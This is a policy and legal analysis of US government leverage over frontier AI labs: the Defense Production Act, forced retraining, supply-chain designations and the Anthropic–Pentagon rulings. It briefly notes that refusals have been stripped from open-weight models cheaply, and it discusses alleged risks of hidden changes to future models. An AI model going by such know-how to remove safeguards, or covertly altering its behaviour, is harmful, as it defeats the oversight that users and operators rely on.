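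Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the government another fallback. It could run one on its own computers, where the developer could neither enforce usage restrictions nor withdraw the model. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and most come from Chinese developers, which the Pentagon has obvious reasons to avoid in sensitive work. But NVIDIA and Reflection, two of the companies with classified-network agreements, develop American open-weight models. A six-month-old model is usually good enough for summarizing reports or drafting routine documents. Open-weight models therefore limit what any lab can charge or demand for ordinary work, much as the 747 limited what the maker of the C-17 could demand.

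The US government can afford to train a frontier model itself. Anthropic spent a total of a little over $10 billion on training and running models up to March 2026, and the Pentagon routinely spends more than that on a single weapons program. The government would also own the model and could train it never to refuse a request.

Keeping up with the private labs would be harder. Anthropic's computing commitments are about four and a half times what the US military spent on procurement in 2018, although they cover many years and mostly serve paying customers. A government lab would have no paying customers to share the cost. It would also need researchers whom the private labs pay far more than the civil service does, and it would have to replace its model every few months. The government might reasonably build a model for a narrow purpose, such as work with nuclear data that no company may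 see. Given the discouraging precedent of the British nuclear sites, a state model meant as a general replacement for the labs would probably be late and expensive.

### When only one or two labs have it

Averages across tasks hide the cases where no replacement exists. The clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations for finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly adopted it while the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk. ChatGPT could replace Claude for writing summaries, but if it had been as good as Mythos at finding software flaws, the NSA would have had little reason to accept the embarrassment of using an Anthropic model.

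Anthropic also had customers for this ability besides the government. It later extended Project Glasswing, the program that gives access to Mythos, to about 150 more organizations in more than fifteen countries. An agency that wanted Mythos was therefore one of many applicants, while Anthropic rationed access and was close to a monopoly seller.

The case of cryptography goes further, because no one could buy the capability at all. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. According to the two labs, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer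 "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

The labs had told the government about the discoveries first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in its own announcement on December 2. Both companies support its call for everyone to move to the new standards sooner, and they have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

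This information was extremely important to the government, and it came from two labs, one of which the Pentagon had excluded. The NSA has its own mathematicians who look for such flaws, and outsiders cannot know whether they had already found these. If they had not, the government learned of a weakness in widely used codes only because the labs ran the tests and shared the results. The government could not have used its budget or a contract clause to get the answer from models it didn't know about.

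The case also shows the limits of the labs' bargaining power. Two of them found weaknesses at about the same time, so neither could count on keeping its findings secret. The labs themselves pointed out that other countries have research labs too. They needed the government in turn, because a company can publish a warning but cannot get every agency, bank and ally to adopt new standards.

### Is this a bilateral monopoly?

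The labs earn nearly all their money from customers other than the government, so the government is not the sole buyer for most uses of AI. It is the sole buyer only of special versions such as Claude Gov and of the staff and systems that a lab sets up for classified work.

Even there, the government is a single buyer only when its agencies act together. They did so after Trump's order in February, but once the California court suspended it, they made their own decisions, and some adopted Mythos. Foreign allies also buy AI for secret work, but they are much smaller customers and may not want to quarrel with Washington.

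The Pentagon has won better terms than ordinary customers get. Anthropic let it do things that the company's commercial policy forbade, and several labs accepted "any lawful use" terms. This looks like the influence of an important buyer. It is weaker evidence of monopsony, because Anthropic granted its exceptions well before anyone threatened it, and the later threats relied on legal powers that an ordinary sole buyer would not have.

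The number of labs that can supply the government varies by task and can change from month to month. In early 2026, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model running on classified networks, so the market for that use was close to a bilateral monopoly, with one buyer and one seller. Anthropic held that position because it was the first to get through the security process, and the Pentagon ended it within months by letting in competitors.

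| Use | Buyers | Frontier sellers | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | The government and millions of others | Several, plus open-weight models | Oligopoly with many buyers |
| Classified work, early 2026 | The US government | Anthropic | Bilateral monopoly |
| Classified work, late 2026 | The US government | Several | Monopsony facing an oligopoly |
| Finding serious new flaws in software or codes | Governments and companies in many countries | One or two at a time | Brief monopoly or duopoly |

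The sellers are usually an oligopoly, and the government is a dominant buyer only in the classified part of the market, so "bilateral monopoly" is wrong as a description of the whole market. The label is still useful when one lab has something the government needs and cannot get elsewhere, because the terms of the deal then depend on bargaining.

Those moments may become more important even if they remain short. A three-month lead in drafting memos gives a lab very little power, but a lab with the same lead in breaking codes could do serious damage, or prevent it, before a rival catches up. The Pentagon can prepare for a lead in routine work by keeping several suppliers approved. That does not help with a lead in something like codebreaking, since the model that matters may be one that its developer has not yet offered to anybody.

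## Can the government force a lab to supply its models?

If bargaining fails, the government may be able to order a lab to supply its models. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude from Anthropic without its usage restrictions. The Pentagon did not follow through (Axios, *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026), so the dispute never tested what the Act can require of an AI lab. The government's legal case is strong if it only wants faster service, arguable if it wants the same model on different terms, and much weaker if it wants the lab to train a different model.

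### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, and its surviving powers are in three titles. Title I contains the power to compel companies. Under its main provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4511, the president can give government orders priority, make companies accept contracts, and allocate goods and services.

Under the Defense Production Act, an agency can mark an order as rated, and the supplier must fill it before its unrated orders. The supplier must then put the same rating on whatever it buys to fill the order, so a rating on a missile order also applies to the firm that makes the missile's wiring. The Pentagon has estimated that it places about 300,000 rated orders a year. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that these include orders for software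 and IT services.

Title I's other two powers go further, and presidents have used them much less. The president can require any company capable of the work to accept a contract and perform it. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. In the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers to redirect vaccines, test kits and medical supplies. But James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used allocation since Korea.

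Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Anthropic takes in $10,000 about every five seconds, so only the prison term is likely to worry its executives. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and defying that order is riskier than paying a fine.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government demand information from companies. The Commerce Department regularly uses this power to survey defense suppliers. The Biden administration applied it to AI in 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report on their training, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Republicans called the order overreach, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information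 is $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies instead of orders. Recent presidents have used it for minerals, munitions and energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical study for the Cato Institute, calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Congress has helped to make it one, partly by broadening the definition of "national defense" over the years, as Levin (2025) notes in congressional testimony. The definition now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A lab would therefore struggle to argue that AI falls outside the Act altogether, especially after Biden's order, and would do better to dispute the government's specific demands.

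### Faster access to the same model

If a war began while a lab's servers were full, a rated order would put the Pentagon's prompts ahead of everyone else's. Rozenshtein considers the government's authority to demand this priority well established, and Anthropic and the Pentagon never argued about it. The rules forbid a supplier to charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. The Act protects the supplier from lawsuits by customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

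A lab's best objection would be that the government was demanding too much of its capacity. Serving a few thousand analysts first would hardly affect other customers, but taking half of a lab's computing capacity would come close to rationing AI for the whole economy. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Computing power might well meet these conditions in a war.

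Priority would not have solved Hegseth's problem, though, because it gives the government the same product other customers get, only sooner, with the usage restrictions still in place.

### The same model without the restrictions

The regulation that implements Title I, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, lets a company reject a rated order if the buyer cannot or will not accept the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The company can also reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". In either case, the Commerce Department can direct the company to accept the order anyway.

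The government would argue that dropping the restrictions does not change the product, because the model's weights and capabilities stay the same. The California court's later description of Anthropic's two limits as "purely contractual" would help the government, although the court was deciding a different question. Anthropic had also relaxed many of its other terms for Claude Gov, which makes the terms look negotiable. The government could add that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product afterwards.

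If that failed, the government could turn to the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses. That power could be read to include requiring a supplier to drop its usage policy.

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells. It did not offer Claude to any customer for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, so on this view the government was ordering something Anthropic did not supply. It could also object that allocation is meant for sharing out scarce goods. Representative French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for the Act, said in March that the Act "should be trying to manage scarcity". Permission to use a model for surveillance cannot become scarce as computing power can, because Anthropic could grant it to every customer.

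Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation arguably favors the government. That seems right on the wording alone, but the history favors Anthropic. The examples from Korea and the pandemic involve distributing goods, and in none of them did a president use allocation to remove a seller's limits on how a customer may use a product.

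The government might not need an order to use a model copy that is already on a classified network. It could ignore the contract's restrictions, and Anthropic could sue for breach if it found out. When a contractor wins such a case, the court normally awards money rather than ordering the government to stop. Compulsion matters more for the next copy, which the lab has not yet handed over.

### A model retrained to remove refusals

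The government could instead order a lab to train the refusals out of a model, but that would probably be asking for a new product. It could argue that the Act covers this, because the Act's definition of "services" includes developing a critical technology item, and retraining Claude might count as that. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, also hold that the Act lets them make companies accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily make.

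Baker disagrees. If Congress had meant to give the government that power, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The major questions doctrine also supports his view. Under this doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they accept that an old or vague statute gives the executive vast power. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would reply that the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress did authorize some compulsion. That reply is convincing for priority orders but less so for an order to redesign a product, which the Act does not mention.

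The closest precedent dates from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI asked courts to make Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software that would disable a security feature. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an 18th-century law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request, concluding that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The better-known case, over a phone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California, ended without a ruling from an appeals court because the FBI found another way into the phone.

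The Defense Production Act gives the government a firmer basis than the FBI had, because it grants a power to compel production. But a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that contradicts the purpose of its own product. An order to strip out refusals would also require much more work than writing unlocking software, because the lab would have to decide which refusals to remove, retrain the model, and check that retraining had not damaged its other abilities.

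Forced retraining also raises an unsettled First Amendment question. If a lab's training choices resemble an editor's choices, an order to remove safeguards on autonomous weapons would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could argue that a model on a classified network is a tool, and that nobody reading its output would take it for Anthropic's opinion. This argument is stronger for a targeting system than for a public chatbot.

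### Why threaten with a power nobody has tested?

The government can benefit from threatening an order even if it isn't sure of winning in court. Baker writes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. A lab has to consider legal costs, bad publicity and a small risk of prosecution. According to Rozenshtein, a lab that received an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend it. A judge can do that within days, but until then the military would have what it wanted.

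Such a threat can lower the price the agency pays, even if the order would probably fail in court. In the invented bargain between an agency and a lab, a deal that kept the restrictions had a price of 42.5. Suppose the agency can now threaten an order that would give it the unrestricted model at a fixed price of 50, with a one in four chance that the courts would uphold it. The agency's expected payoff without a deal rises from 30 to 35, and the lab's falls from 10 to 0. They still do best by signing the restricted deal, but its price drops by 7.5, to 35.

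The same threat gives the lab little reason to drop its restrictions. If the lab signs the unrestricted deal at 50, it loses 30. If it refuses, the order can at most impose the same loss, and the lab will probably win in court. A lab that loses in court can also tell its staff and customers that it had no choice, unlike one that signed. The threat of compulsion is therefore milder than the threat of blacklisting, and Hegseth may have needed both to make refusal look worse than signing.

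The threat of an order did not change Anthropic's position. Rozenshtein, writing two days before the deadline, thought the company looked isolated, because other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work and xAI had agreed for classified work. But those agreements also weakened the case for an order, because they made it harder for the Pentagon to claim that it needed Claude in particular.

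The government also has a reason not to test this power in court. Although a win would show every lab that usage restrictions last only until the president objects, every lab could ignore the next threat if the government lost. An official who expects to lose, or is unsure, may prefer to keep threatening to use the power.

### Essential and a security risk

Calling Claude essential does not strictly contradict calling its maker a security risk, though Rozenshtein found the two difficult to reconcile. A country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as the United States did when it launched military satellites on rockets with Russian engines. The sensible response is to keep buying temporarily while looking for a replacement, which is roughly what the six-month phase-out of Claude allowed.

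Forced retraining is harder to defend on these grounds. If the Pentagon believed its lawyers' later argument about hidden policy judgments, it had little reason to want a new model built by the same people against their will. An order would also have created evidence for Anthropic, which could have cited a finding that Claude was essential in any lawsuit over the designation.

### Congress has renewed the Act only for a few months at a time

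Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Congress avoided a second lapse of the Defense Production Act in September by extending it in a stopgap spending law. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text for the law, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry date to December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and became law on September 2. In October, the administration was planning to use the Act's funds to increase fuel refining, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense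 Production Act* (2026).

A longer renewal of the Defense Production Act has been harder to pass. The House included one, through 2031, in the annual defense bill it passed 216 to 212, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. The Senate's version of the bill was stalled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). If the Act lapses again, agencies could not issue new rated contracts. They could arguably still place rated orders under existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, written during the 2025 lapse.

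None of these extensions dealt with AI. On March 4, days after the ultimatum expired, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, tried to add an AI provision to a House bill renewing the Act. The provision would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology in ways that could harm Americans. In *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), he accepts that the Pentagon may ignore a supplier's advice or buy from someone else, but objects to punishing the supplier for its advice. He also argues that the Pentagon's promise to follow the law means little because "there is no law" on these uses of AI.

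The committee rejected the amendment by 16 votes to 25. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports the Republicans' reasons. Warren Davidson of Ohio thought the amendment was out of place in a usually bipartisan bill when Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI. Hill worried about "undercutting all government authority" and said defense purchases will always include uses that somebody objects to. The amendment was mainly about retaliation, so passing it might not have settled whether Title I can override a usage restriction.

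Currently, the president can use Title I after merely considering an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The DPA Modernization Act, which the committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would let the president use it only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But presidents declare national emergencies themselves, and dozens are usually in force at once, so a determined president could probably meet the new condition. The bill would also raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

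A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the Pentagon write new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

### Other ways to take or use a model

The original Act also let the government requisition property, meaning take it for public use. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to seize a lab's servers would therefore need another legal authority.

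The Constitution does not give the president a general power to seize companies in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress has given presidents some emergency powers since then, but the main economic one covers property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The government could use it to interfere with an American lab's foreign customers or investors, which would hurt the lab but would not give the government access to its models.

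The draft law of 1948 comes closer. It still allows the president to place compulsory orders for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, and to take over the plant of a company that refuses. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, so a court would have to decide whether model weights are an article. If the government took over, it would also have to run the lab.

Patents are less of an obstacle. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government and its contractors can use a patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for reasonable compensation. The Pentagon could therefore have another contractor build a system that uses a lab's patented methods. But labs keep their weights and much of their training knowledge secret, and the right to use a patented invention doesn't oblige a lab to hand over its weights or explain how to reproduce them.

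The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. Paying does not itself authorize a taking, so the government would still need a law that lets it force a transfer of weights. The transfer could also be very expensive. Liccardo described Anthropic in March as a $380 billion company, which is about a third of the defense budget in the House bill. A copy of the weights would cost less than the whole company, but a court would struggle to price an unrestricted license that Anthropic had never sold. Courts normally base compensation on market value, so Anthropic would probably get nothing for its moral objection.

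The government could also buy part of a lab. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. The company cited Title III in its filings as the authority for the purchase, although Title III does not explicitly mention buying shares. The House bill would allow such purchases only if the government ended up with less than 15% of the company. A stake that size could give the Pentagon some influence over a lab, but not enough to set its usage policy alone.

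### What an order cannot obtain

An order applies to a company, but nothing in the Act stops its researchers from resigning, and those best able to retrain a model could easily find jobs at another lab. Those who stayed might do the work badly without deliberately sabotaging it. An inspector can count 24 fighter aircraft and test whether they fly. The Pentagon can also test a retrained model, but the test will not show how much better the model would have been if the team had wanted to make it.

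If the government had a model's weights, it could try to retrain the model without the lab's help. Researchers have removed refusals from open-weight models with fairly little computing power, so this may be more practical than forcing an unwilling lab to do it. But the government would first have to get the weights from the lab. The lab could object to an order for them on the same grounds as an order for a new product, and would probably fight it harder than any other demand.

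The government would find it harder to obtain a lab's next model. The regulation lets a company reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A model still in internal testing seems to fit that description. The government also has to know that a model exists before it can order it, and the information power in Title VII is more useful for that than anything in Title I. A reporting rule like Biden's could require a lab to disclose what it has trained and its test results, which would burden the lab much less than an order to deliver the model.

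Time also limits what the government can gain from compulsion. Anthropic's lawsuit in California took more than five months to reach a final ruling, and in seven months the Pentagon moved most of its classified work to other models. If a judge suspended a supply order during the case, the government could spend most of the model's useful life in court. Compulsion is more promising in a sudden emergency, when the military needs more of a model it already runs and cannot wait for another lab's model to pass testing.

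## Can the government punish a lab by shutting it out?

Hegseth carried out his threat to shut Anthropic out, but not his threat to order it to supply Claude. Two courts have since ruled on whether he could shut the company out. In practice, their rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but don't let it pressure Anthropic's other customers to drop the company.

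### Four ways to shut out a supplier

"Blacklisting" a supplier can mean declining to buy from it, designating it under section 3252 or section 4713, or ordering other companies to stop dealing with it.

The government needs the least justification when it declines to buy. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government, like a private business, can choose whom it deals with. An agency does not have to show that a product is dangerous, though it must follow the usual purchasing rules. Anthropic never disputed this. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the company's case in California, wrote in March that everyone agreed the Pentagon could drop Claude and find another vendor (reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

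But an agency cannot end a contract to punish a supplier for speaking out on a public issue. To bar a company from all federal contracts, it normally uses suspension or debarment, procedures that give the company notice and a chance to respond. Trump's order of February 27 gave Anthropic neither, and it applied even to agencies with no role in national security.

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might tamper with a national security system by sabotaging it, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or undermining it in some other way. Such systems include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces and inside weapons. The law also covers parts bought for those systems, but not equipment that a contractor happens to acquire while doing the work.

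Before using section 3252, the defense secretary must consult purchasing officials and find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The secretary must also tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The supplier gets no hearing beforehand, presumably because Congress was thinking of foreign enemies.

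Section 4713, enacted in 2018, is broader. The head of any executive agency can use it for that agency's purchases. It covers information technology generally, and the risk can come from "any person", not only an adversary. The agency must still find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The normal procedure under section 4713 gives the supplier notice and 30 days to object before the agency decides. But an agency head who finds an urgent national security need can exclude the supplier first and consider its objections later, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The supplier then has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

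Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but no statute authorized the order, as the government later conceded. Lin called it a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on a company through the firms it trades with. Contractors still had reason to obey, because the Pentagon has so much freedom in choosing contractors that it could quietly stop giving work to any firm that ignored the order.

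### Why Anthropic won in California

Lin's final ruling, on August 27, covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute over the facts that mattered.

For its free-speech claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but argued that contract negotiations aren't protected speech. Lin answered that Anthropic was debating how far the government may use powerful AI, and that the Supreme Court had already treated contract talks between public employers and unions as matters of great public concern.

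Lin found evidence of the motive in the government's own statements. In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's public "spat" with the department as a reason not to trust the company. The government had also announced the punishment on social media before it began the formal process, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

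The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, partly because nobody in the record mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

Courts give the government more room when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under the Pickering test, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's interest in getting its work done. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a customer who merely ends a contract does not forbid other companies to deal with the supplier. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not say yes or no.

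An appeal might depend on how Lin read the hostile language. Earlier in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, had rejected a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union against an executive order. The hostile remarks in that case were in a separate sheet of talking points. Lin found Anthropic's case different because the attacks on the company were in the orders themselves.

On due process, Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work, and that these losses together entitled the company to a fair procedure. She relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless there is real urgency, the government must tell the company what it plans to do, share its unclassified evidence and let the company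 reply.

A reply from Anthropic could have mattered. The main fear in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do so.

### What counts as an adversary

Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the definition in section 3252. Lin held that the law applies to covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, not to a supplier's openly stated contract terms. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements."

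The government also argued that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin saw no link between public hostility and sabotage. She noted that many defense software vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update, and that Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that made a company an adversary, a secretary could designate any supplier who was difficult to deal with.

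*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case against Lin's decision. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Thayer argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander could face this uncertainty even if the supplier had no wish to sabotage anything.

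That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a weaker one for using section 3252, because an objection that a supplier writes into its contract is the opposite of hidden tampering. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions, with Anthropic's help. The government replied that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. That concern is reasonable, but Michael's memorandum never raised it.

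The Pentagon also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth signed a statement that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but Lin found no sign that anybody had considered one. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none contained the required discussion of alternatives. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment in place of the under secretary for intelligence. He said a reorganization had given his office the job, but the Pentagon had not changed its rules to match. He finished the assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

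The Pentagon's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. On March 17, Michael stated under oath that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had come up with its reasons after making the decision.

### What the government won in California

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments, that Trump had no power under any statute or the Constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. She did so because the company had mentioned a few purchasing laws only in passing. Her ruling therefore does not prevent a president from telling all agencies to drop a product for a legitimate reason. Trump's order failed because it punished speech and gave Anthropic no chance to respond.

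The government also defeated some claims against individual agencies. Anthropic had sued under a law that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Lin ruled for five agencies on that claim (the health, commerce and veterans departments, NASA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission) because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision. Four others won on every claim because they had done nothing to carry out the order. One was the National Endowment for the Arts, which Lin had used in March as an example of how unreasonably broad the order was.

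Her remedy let the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from someone else, but it did not let the Pentagon keep the section 3252 designation or the ban on contractors.

### Why Anthropic lost in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had indicated its leaning in April, when it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

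They formed the majority on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's opinion, which found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, whether the department or its contractors built it into military systems. Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 law or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job.

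By then the government was relying mostly on its argument about hidden changes to future models. Section 4713 requires a risk of manipulation, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that Anthropic had planned any. A judge who accepts that tests can miss a hidden change, and that the supplier objects to some lawful uses, has little basis for telling a wartime defense secretary that the risk is too small to justify an exclusion.

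This reasoning could apply to nearly any lab, since the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models. If a supplier can lose the Pentagon's trust by insisting on contract terms, section 4713 lets every agency head exclude a company for bargaining hard. But the exclusion covers only the agency's own systems and the contractors who work on them.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim. It attributed the designation to the company's refusal to agree to contract terms, not to anything the company had said, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

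Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", despite Michael's efforts to show it, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The law refers to sabotage and malicious functions, so a judge who thinks those words set the standard will want some sign of bad intent.

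*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress had described in its own words the threats it had in mind. Lin also looked to Congress's words when she interpreted section 3252, using the Senate's 2010 report to confirm her reading. That approach may work less well for section 4713, because Congress chose broader language in that later section, and a court should assume it did so deliberately.

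The urgent procedure made the case harder for Anthropic to fight. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it had received the formal determination on March 19, ten days after it sued. It later asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and the court's docket, reproduced by Clearinghouse, shows that the Pentagon had answered by June 4. The designation stayed in place, and in September the court denied both of Anthropic's petitions against it.

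### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions. Lin could not review the section 4713 designation because Congress sent those challenges to the D.C. Circuit, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing section 3252 or Hegseth's ban on contractors. Anthropic can fail to qualify as an "adversary" under section 3252 and still be "any person" under section 4713. Keeping a model out of military systems is also much easier to justify than keeping it away from every company that supplies the Army, including those that sell boots.

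The courts did disagree on some points, though. Both had Michael's memorandum. Lin read it as evidence that the Pentagon was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon was responding to a refusal. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse acting without notice, but according to Morse, the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent security grounds. The majority there was satisfied with reasons that Lin called contrived.

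Neither court has to follow the other, so the conflict can last until a higher court settles it.

| Measure | Who has to obey it | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to buy | The agency that decides | Lawful, unless the aim is to punish speech |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and suppliers of its national security systems | Unlawful, according to Lin |
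| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon and contractors working on its systems | In force |
| Ban on contractors | Every company that works with the military | Unlawful, according to Lin |

Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude again. The section 4713 exclusion keeps it out of the systems that defense contractors build or run for the Pentagon, but they can use it in their other business.

The outcomes of both cases could still change. As of November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not answered Anthropic's October 13 request for a rehearing. Granting it would require a majority of the court's active judges and would not in itself lift the exclusion. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the day after Lin's ruling that the government would probably appeal. The government had already appealed her temporary order from March to the Ninth Circuit,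 and both sides had asked that court to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### What the measures cost Anthropic

Anthropic made two predictions in court. Rao's March estimate of "hundreds of millions" of dollars covered customers who would stop using Claude in their Pentagon work but keep it for everything else. The larger prediction was that, if all the measures stayed in force, Anthropic would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026.

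Events in the first weeks made the larger figure seem possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about working with it. Investors raised similar concerns. Several law firms told clients that military contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

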